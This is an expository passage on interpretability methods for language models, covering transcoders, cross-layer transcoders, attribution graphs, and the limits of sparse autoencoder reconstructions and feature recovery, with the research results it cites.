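$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{autoencoder}}=\lVert\mathbf{y}-\text{SAE}(\mathbf{y})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcoder}}=\lVert\mathbf{y}-\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1 .$$

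Unlike the autoencoder, the transcoder receives only the block's input, so it has to do the block's work with a few active latents.

Each active latent adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and the encoder of a later transcoder reads the stream with a dot product. If latent $i$ has strength $z_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and a later latent $j$ has encoder row $\mathbf{e}_j$, then $i$ contributes

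$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j)$$

to the pre-activation of $j$ on the same token. For example, if the dot product is 0.5 and latent $i$ has strength 3, it contributes 1.5. In another text, where its strength is 1, it contributes 0.5. The dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every text.

A latent can also influence later tokens through attention. Each head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix and an attention weight that depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights from the text under study and treat them as constants, so the latent's contribution is again a product, with the head's matrix and attention weight as extra factors.

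The dot product of a latent's encoder row with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens would activate the latent directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests Slavic surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues used such lists to guess what later latents respond to without reading any of the texts that activate them. They traced the connections into one ninth-layer latent back to a semicolon, a surname, a year and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

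How accurately transcoders describe a model, compared with autoencoders, seems to depend on the model and the training. In tests on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders disturbed the model's predictions no more than autoencoders with the same number of active latents, and sometimes less, but they had tuned the learning rate only for the transcoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Lieberum and colleagues found transcoders did worse in all six layers they compared on Gemma 2 2B. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports equal or slightly better results for transcoders in six comparisons on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The main reason to use transcoders is therefore that they make the connections easier to calculate.

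Dunefsky and colleagues also compared latents with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 37. They kept a few units in one important MLP block and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, latents preserved the model's preference for valid years better than neurons did. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Without that latent, a handful of others recovered most of the performance, but never all of it. This supports the view that training finds more compact units, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder latents are effectively just neurons.

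### Latents that write to several layers

Transcoders for separate layers often learn the same thing. In many models, the activation vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information for later layers to use it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, a graph made with one transcoder per layer contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents.

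Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{z}^{\ell'},$$

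where $\mathbf{z}^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty. For a latent of strength $z_i$, the penalty is $\lambda\tanh(c\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert z_i)$, where $c$ is a constant and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is all of the latent's decoder directions joined end to end. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so a very strong latent costs hardly more than a fairly strong one. This brings the penalty closer to counting active latents.

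In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. The average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model, with up to 10 million latents, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, with up to 30 million. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 latents active on each token, and the largest for Haiku had 235.

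### From the replacement model to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder's output for that of every MLP block and call the result a replacement model. Their best one for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, 50% is low for a model meant to explain another one. Errors build up because each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it.

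A local replacement model is built to study a single prompt. It adds the transcoder's error back to each MLP output as an error node, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The local model reproduces every activation and logit exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that it reaches the output in the same way as the original.

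Freezing these quantities leaves the latents' own thresholds as the only nonlinearities. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell})^{\top}J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{e}_t .$$

The source has strength $z_s$ and reads at layer $\ell_s$, and $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. The target reads at layer $\ell_t$ with encoder row $\mathbf{e}_t$. The frozen Jacobian $J_{\ell}$ combines all routes from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads, excluding those that pass through another MLP block. If the source writes to only one layer and no attention is involved, $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier product.

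The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The weights of a latent's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, so the graph accounts for each latent's activity without the approximations of integrated gradients. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property in GPT-2 small, with both autoencoders and transcoders.

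Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If one latent supplies half the input of another, which supplies 40% of the output's, that path carries 20%. Adding up all paths of every length gives

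$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I,$$

where $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges. The entries of $B$ show how much each node influences the output. By default, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence, and then keep the edges that carry 98% of what remains.

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. The table shows a graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from non-error nodes that remain in the graph. Higher is better, unlike with the completeness used for circuits in the previous sections.

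| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore read the examples that activate the latents most strongly, label the latents by hand and merge those with similar roles into groups called supernodes.

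### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

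The graph contains both a multi-step route and a direct one. Latents for Dallas promote latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" promote a group that makes the model name a capital. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group both promote a "say Austin" group, and they also raise the logit for "Austin" directly. The Dallas latents also have direct positive connections to "Austin".

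Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of latents in the original model, setting each latent to a negative multiple of its usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

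They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger interventions. These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, even though a shortcut also exists. Arora and colleagues later found a version of this circuit made of neurons.

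Some of the agreement between a graph and its interventions is automatic. The intervention adds a latent's decoder directions to the model with the attention weights frozen, so its direct effect on the next latent is almost certain to match the edge. The effects on later latents and on the output are more informative. Setting latents to zero was often too weak to change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues chose the intervention strengths by trial and error. They suspect that zeroing is too weak because a group of latents captures only part of the mechanism it represents.

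As a broader check, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. However, predictions got worse over more layers. When they disturbed both the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

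Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they say even these examples describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The cost of training and results on open models

A cross-layer transcoder needs many more decoder weights than a set of ordinary ones with the same number of latents, because each latent writes to half of the layers on average. Ameisen and colleagues estimate these training costs for Google's Gemma 2 models:

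| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Operations | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

At six operations per parameter per token, the first row implies a transcoder with about 63 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as the language model it describes. Ameisen and colleagues still found cross-layer transcoders at least as good as per-layer ones for the same training compute, because they need fewer latents to reach a given quality. They add that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can also give useful graphs.

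Other groups have since reproduced the method on open models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software and used it to train one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Storing the activations as 8-bit numbers and compressing them reduced the disk space needed from about 20 terabytes to about 4, although the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. Once few enough latents are active, the software also saves computation by fetching only their decoder directions.

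Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used ready-made per-layer transcoders to test whether one of Lindsey and colleagues' findings holds in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The finding was that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began and influenced both its last word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if it has both effects, because a model can represent a coming word without adjusting the words before it to fit.

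In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, the model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". It should say "an" because the word after that will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model usually got the cases with "an" right. Its graphs show latents for accountants promoting latents that lead to "an". Setting such planning latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts where the models had failed made it more likely. These effects were much weaker when all the other latents were frozen, which suggests that the influence passes through intermediate steps, as the graphs show.

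In poetry, by contrast, the Qwen-3 models seem to choose a rhyme early without preparing for it, at least in most couplets. Changing the rhyme latents at the end of a couplet's first line often made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme, but the words before the rhyme did not suit the new ending any better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen could not easily check other models of similar ability because few open transcoders exist for them.

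### One prompt at a time, with attention taken as given

The Dallas graph explains one answer to one prompt. Researchers would also like a map of connections that holds for all text. Multiplying decoder weights by encoder weights gives a candidate, but because millions of latents share the residual stream, two latents that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Such weights have no effect on real text, and they make it harder to find the ones that do.

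Ameisen and colleagues got clearer maps by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its two latents are active together. This weighting works badly for connections that suppress, because a latent that reliably switches off another is rarely active at the same time. They had more success in a narrow domain, the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promote latents for sums ending in 5.

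Frozen attention is a more serious limit. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because that "Sally" also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter in the question and omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limit makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

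Later work has begun to explain attention as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B made with a method from the research group OpenMOSS. The method adds sparse attention units to the transcoders, and the graphs list the pairs of latents that made each unit attend to a particular token. Draye and colleagues, who use cross-layer transcoders, still freeze attention and call explaining it an important next step.

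Grouping latents also depends on human judgement. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each "say during" latent covered only some of the contexts, and the latents became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Grouping such latents into a supernode can restore the general concept, but no automatic method the researchers tried could form all the groups they needed, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

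### The right output by the wrong mechanism

An autoencoder only has to describe what an activation contains, but a transcoder also implies how the model computes a layer's output. That implied mechanism can be wrong even if the transcoder predicts the output correctly. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the transcoder's mechanism and the model's "mechanistic faithfulness."

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which the true mechanism is known. The model returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

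$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with its first three inputs set to 1 and the rest to 0. The true mechanism uses three active latents for this point. The transcoder instead learned one latent that detected the point and produced the full output, and it learned to keep the three ordinary latents off for that point. This lowered the sparsity penalty, although the model has no special mechanism for the point.

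Such a latent gives wrong answers near the repeated point, and a test on that point alone would miss them. Suppose the latent adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. At (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). At (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) if the ordinary latents stay off, whereas the model gives (0.9, 1, 1).

Olah proposes penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's during training. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. In the model, each output depends only on its own input, but the memorising latent makes each of the transcoder's three outputs depend on all three inputs. The penalty removed the memorising latent, though it left some of the other latents slightly distorted. Olah presents this result as preliminary. An exact match may also be undesirable in real models,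 because superposition would add irrelevant entries to the model's Jacobian that the transcoder would then have to copy.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed at ICML 2026, demonstrates this on a small model that computes a logical function in two stages. The first layer checks whether two inputs differ and whether two others differ, and the second layer checks whether both answers are yes. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers using only first-layer latents. Its graph therefore shows the inputs determining the final answer directly, although the model cannot produce that answer without the intermediate results.

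The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of a latent's decoder vectors, joined end to end as one long vector. If one latent writes equally long vectors to four layers instead of one, that length only doubles, whereas four separate latents, one in each layer, would be penalised four times. In real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different mechanisms for the same behaviour. For a memorised software licence in Gemma 2 2B, the per-layer graph showed general grammatical latents with a few corrections for the licence, while the cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the disagreement doesn't show which graph is wrong.

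Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk in their Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, but the shorter cross-layer graph did not show this. They argue that training on varied text and matching the output of every layer, instead of only the final one, limits how far the transcoder's mechanisms can diverge from the original model's. In their disturbance tests on the 18-layer model, both kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of the changes about equally well, so the shortcuts did not make cross-layer transcoders clearly worse overall. But an average over many disturbances can hide a missing step in a particular circuit. Anyone whose conclusion depends on whether a step is present needs to test it by intervening on the original model.

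## What the reconstruction leaves out

The error nodes in the last two sections hold the reconstruction error, which is the part of an activation that the dictionary misses. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, this error accounts for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. Even a small error can contain information that the model's output depends on.

A dictionary can explain almost all of the variation in an activation and still drop information that later layers use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first varies with the topic of the text and has a standard deviation of 10. The second is 0.5 after a plural subject and −0.5 after a singular one. A dictionary that reproduces only the first entry explains 99.75% of the variation. But if a later layer multiplies the second entry by 8 to set the difference between the logits of "are" and "is",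 dropping that entry lowers the probability of the correct verb, out of those two, from 98% to 50%. Conversely, a large error does no harm if it lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

### Errors in the activation and damage to the predictions

Explained variance measures the error in the reconstructed activation. To measure the damage to the model's predictions, researchers splice the reconstruction into the running model and report either the increase in loss or the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so if the splice changes only the other tokens' probabilities, the KL divergence rises but the loss stays the same.

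Gao and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction made the model perform as if it had been trained with only 10% of the computation. Training methods have since improved, but newer work has also found that reconstructions with high explained variance can still contain large errors.

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on some tokens. As a result, most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, which autoencoders reproduce almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out how much this flatters the score. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variation, and the autoencoder leaves a share $u$ of the total unexplained, then the unexplained share of everything else is about

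$$\frac{u}{1-w}.$$

With $w=0.99$ and $u=0.002$, the autoencoder explains 99.8% of the total but misses 20% of what lies outside the dominant direction. In practice, an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the rest. Across the models tested, the share missed outside the dominant direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

Those dictionaries had only four latents per dimension, and wider ones should miss less. The distortion was also far milder in Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall figure. One remedy that takes little compute is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this reduced the damage to the predictions by up to 44% with the same number of active latents.

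### Comparing the errors with random ones

An autoencoder's errors might change a model's predictions more than their size suggests. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on 2 million tokens in GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, by replacing each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point as far from the original as the reconstruction was. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

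Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, barely changed the predictions. Correlated errors on neighbouring tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token.

Gurnee suspected that random points might be a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and most of a random step lies in directions that later layers may barely use. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore took steps along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. These steps changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did, although the match varied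 considerably between layers.

The errors are therefore not unusually harmful compared with other changes that resemble real differences between activations. One reader of the post argued that some of the gap Gurnee found might even be evidence in the autoencoder's favour. If a dictionary has the right directions but gets the strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along directions that later layers use, whereas a random change is nearly at right angles to all of them. But this doesn't make the reconstruction a better substitute for the original activation.

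Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations out of latents in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect the model's output. The artificial activations had no such plateaus, even when their latents had realistic statistics and geometry. An arbitrary sparse combination of latents is therefore not enough to produce an activation that behaves like a real one.

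### The part that wider dictionaries keep missing

Gao and colleagues could fit their GPT-4 results better with a formula in which the error approaches a constant, rather than zero, as the dictionary grows. That constant is about 20% of the variation with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. The formula can't hold for unlimited widths, but it describes the sizes they could train. The constant error may mean that autoencoders miss more than rare features, since wider dictionaries would gradually find those. One explanation they propose is that activations contain some unstructured noise.

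In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the reconstruction leaves out, which they call dark matter, using published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector from the original activation, then tested it on 97,000 others.

The test is based on the idea that a linear map can predict the error caused by missing features. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and a linear map can compute the strength from the activation. Encoder mistakes, such as activating the wrong latent, depend on thresholds, so they are much harder for a linear map to predict.

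Depending on the autoencoder, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors. A separate linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in their squared length, so one can estimate from an activation how large its reconstruction error will be. Wide dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linearly predictable error but left the nonlinear error about the same size. This suggests that adding latents alone won't bring the nonlinear error below a certain level. The evidence for such a limit is weaker in other layers, where the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

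Engels and colleagues found that adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. They also trained new autoencoders on each part to look for features that the first dictionary had missed. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These small differences are only modest evidence that the two parts differ in kind. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for better latents and strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part.

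Engels and colleagues tested whether latents elsewhere in the model could account for the error, which would help with finding circuits. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they could predict at most about 10% of the error from the reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer.

### Errors across many layers

In a circuit through the whole model, the errors of many dictionaries can accumulate. Suppose that researchers replace the activations in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions, and that each replacement keeps 98% of the signal relevant to some behaviour. The share that survives is

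$$0.98^{26}\approx 0.59 .$$

The 59% estimate assumes that every layer loses the same share of what reaches it, that the losses are independent, and that no later layer repairs or amplifies the damage. None of these is likely to hold exactly. If every layer dropped the identical 2% of the signal, 98% would survive. If later layers amplified the early errors, much less than 59% could survive. Errors at different layers seem to overlap, since Gurnee found that tokens with unusually harmful errors at one layer tended to have them at other layers too.

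Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, measured how SAE errors accumulate in Gemma 2 2B for subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. They replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token before the verb with their averages. In the first ten layers, replacing the nodes of a few neighbouring layers at a time left faithfulness between 0.8 and 1. Replacing the eight nodes in layers 11 to 18 together reduced it to about 0.3, and replacing those in every layer except the last two reduced it to 0.13.

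These tests used only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences where the model clearly preferred the right verb, because faithfulness can take absurd values when the full model does little better than the fully ablated one. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, the filter lowered average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the sentences that were kept and failed almost completely on the rest.

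### What error nodes do to a circuit

Keeping the error nodes preserves the model's behaviour but leaves part of the explanation in a form nobody can interpret. When Kutsyk and colleagues ablated the error nodes, faithfulness was 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The earlier error nodes had evidently been helping to produce those latents, which include one for plural subjects. A circuit diagram can therefore label the plural latent correctly but omit much of how the model determined that the subject was plural.

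These error nodes must contain some information about the subject, because giving them the values they have for a subject of the other number pushed the model towards the other verb form. Exactly what they contain is unclear. They may hold features that the dictionaries missed, or half-finished steps of a computation that the model spreads over several layers. Some of the effect of ablating them might not depend on task-specific information, because ablation could make the activations so unnatural that later layers stop working properly.

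Researchers can instead leave the error nodes out, as Yin and colleagues did when they compared their regression method with SHIFT. Every remaining node may then be readable, but the circuit describes a model that runs on reconstructions. If that model makes different predictions from the original, or makes the same ones through different computations, the circuit may not explain the original model even if it describes the modified one correctly.

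Marks and colleagues defend error nodes as part of a "principled decomposition" of the behaviour into latents and whatever the autoencoders have not yet captured. They noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the effect in circuits made with better autoencoders, so this share could measure an autoencoder's quality. Their defence is a good answer to the objection that error nodes hide a problem, because the graph shows where the explanation stops.

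A low attribution score for an error node does not show that the dictionary has captured everything important at that point, because the score sums the effects of everything in the error vector. If one missing feature raises the metric by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the node scores zero and drops out of the circuit, although the model uses both features. Arora and colleagues cite these error terms as one reason for tracing circuits through neurons, which are the model's own values and so have no reconstruction error.

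### Training on the model's outputs

An ordinary autoencoder has no way of knowing which parts of an activation matter to the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the squared error in the training loss with the damage to the predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y})+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1 ,$$

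where $\mathbf{y}$ is the language model's output probabilities and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is what they become when the reconstruction is in place. In the example at the start of this section, such an autoencoder would have a strong reason to keep the small entry for plural subjects. On GPT-2 small, this end-to-end training raised the language model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary training did at the same L0. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

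However, end-to-end training can preserve the model's predictions while changing how later layers produce them. With the end-to-end reconstruction, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary reconstruction. Runs with different random starts also learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises differences in the activations of all later layers. The table compares the three methods on one layer of GPT-2 small.

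| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The second version kept most of the gain and learned similar latents from different initializations. It also kept activations in later layers about as close to the originals as ordinary training did. But individual end-to-end latents may not affect a model's output more than ordinary ones. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along the directions of single latents, the end-to-end latents did not change the output more.

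The computation is a bigger obstacle for large models. To compare outputs, researchers must run the whole language model instead of stopping at the layer they are studying, and they can't store one set of activations and reuse it for several autoencoders. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, calculates that for six autoencoders on a middle layer, this could multiply the computation needed to generate activations by up to 48.

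Karvonen instead trains with the squared error as usual and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the increase in loss. On Gemma 2 2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little, which suggests that much of the increase has a single cause that is easy to fix.

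Karvonen expects this fine-tuning to make error nodes less influential in circuits, but did not build any circuits to check. Results on SAEBench's practical tests were mixed. For ReLU autoencoders, for example, single latents became better at identifying known concepts, but removing unwanted correlations from a classifier worked less well. Autoencoders trained purely end-to-end reconstruct activations less accurately than ordinarily trained ones, so their error nodes contain more of the activation, even if the model's output depends less on them.

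## Whether training finds features known to be there

The third premise of the argument for sparse autoencoders is that training recovers the directions a model uses. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain the wrong directions. Nobody can check the premise directly on a language model, because its feature directions are unknown. But researchers can build artificial activations from directions they chose, or study a task whose circuit they already know, and see whether training finds the known features.

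### Artificial activations made of 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. To make each activation, they switched each feature on or off at random, with about 20 on at a time, and added up the active directions, each with a strength of around 1. They gave the autoencoders the correct settings, 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. After training, they compared each true direction with the nearest decoder direction.

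In one version of the data, each feature was active on one in 160 activations. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Autoencoder | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any vector in the BatchTopK dictionary. With varied frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%.

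TopK's 99.9% on the task with equal frequencies shows that the activations contain enough information to find nearly every direction, and that an autoencoder with an ordinary one-step encoder can find them. The other three designs could have held the same dictionary, but training led them to a different one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

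Activations can be reconstructed without the true features because there are so many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation has a cosine similarity with it of roughly 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. If one subtracts that part, picks the direction closest to what is left, and repeats, about $0.88^{20}\approx0.08$ of the squared length remains after 20 rounds, although none of the chosen directions is a feature. An autoencoder picks its latents in one step and can't search this thoroughly, but the unsuccessful designs evidently found some wrong directions that worked fairly well.

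### Why the rare features are lost

In the version with varied frequencies, the most common tenth of the features account for about 63% of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. Rare features barely affect the average squared error, so an autoencoder that did not represent the rarer half at all would lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Using latents to reconstruct the common features slightly better reduces the error more than using them for the rare features.

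When some features were more common than others, all four designs recovered almost only the most common ones. Matryoshka found a few more moderately common features than the others but missed some of the most common. Even TopK, which had found nearly every feature when the frequencies were equal, missed more than half. Each dictionary had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain the misses.

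This test is probably harsher than real activations. It had 20 active features out of 3,200 in 100 dimensions, while a simple readout can reliably identify only about 12, according to the rough limit of $d/\log n$ that Ivanitskiy and colleagues derived. But the test's features were active independently of one another, unlike real ones, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would make recovery even harder.

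*SynthSAEBench* is a less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Its features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a general one such as "dog" is. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features to capture.

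None of the five designs compared recovered the features fully. The comparison treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and gives it an F1 score, which is 1 for a detector with no misses and no false alarms. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect them. The shortfall is modest compared with the near-total failures in the smaller experiment. But these activations are sums of feature directions, so the shortfall can't be explained by that hypothesis being false.

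Different designs came out best in the two experiments. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data, Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK, which the original comparison had left out. Allowing 100 active latents, about three times the true number of active features, raised the similarity for all four. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the training settings, and neither ranking is a safe guide to choosing a dictionary for a language model.

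In both experiments, how well an autoencoder reconstructed its input was a poor guide to how well it recovered the true features. Matching Pursuit, one of the designs in *SynthSAEBench*, picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each before picking the next, much like the search described above. It gave the best reconstructions and some of the worst matches to the true features. When the same number of features shared fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its matches got worse.

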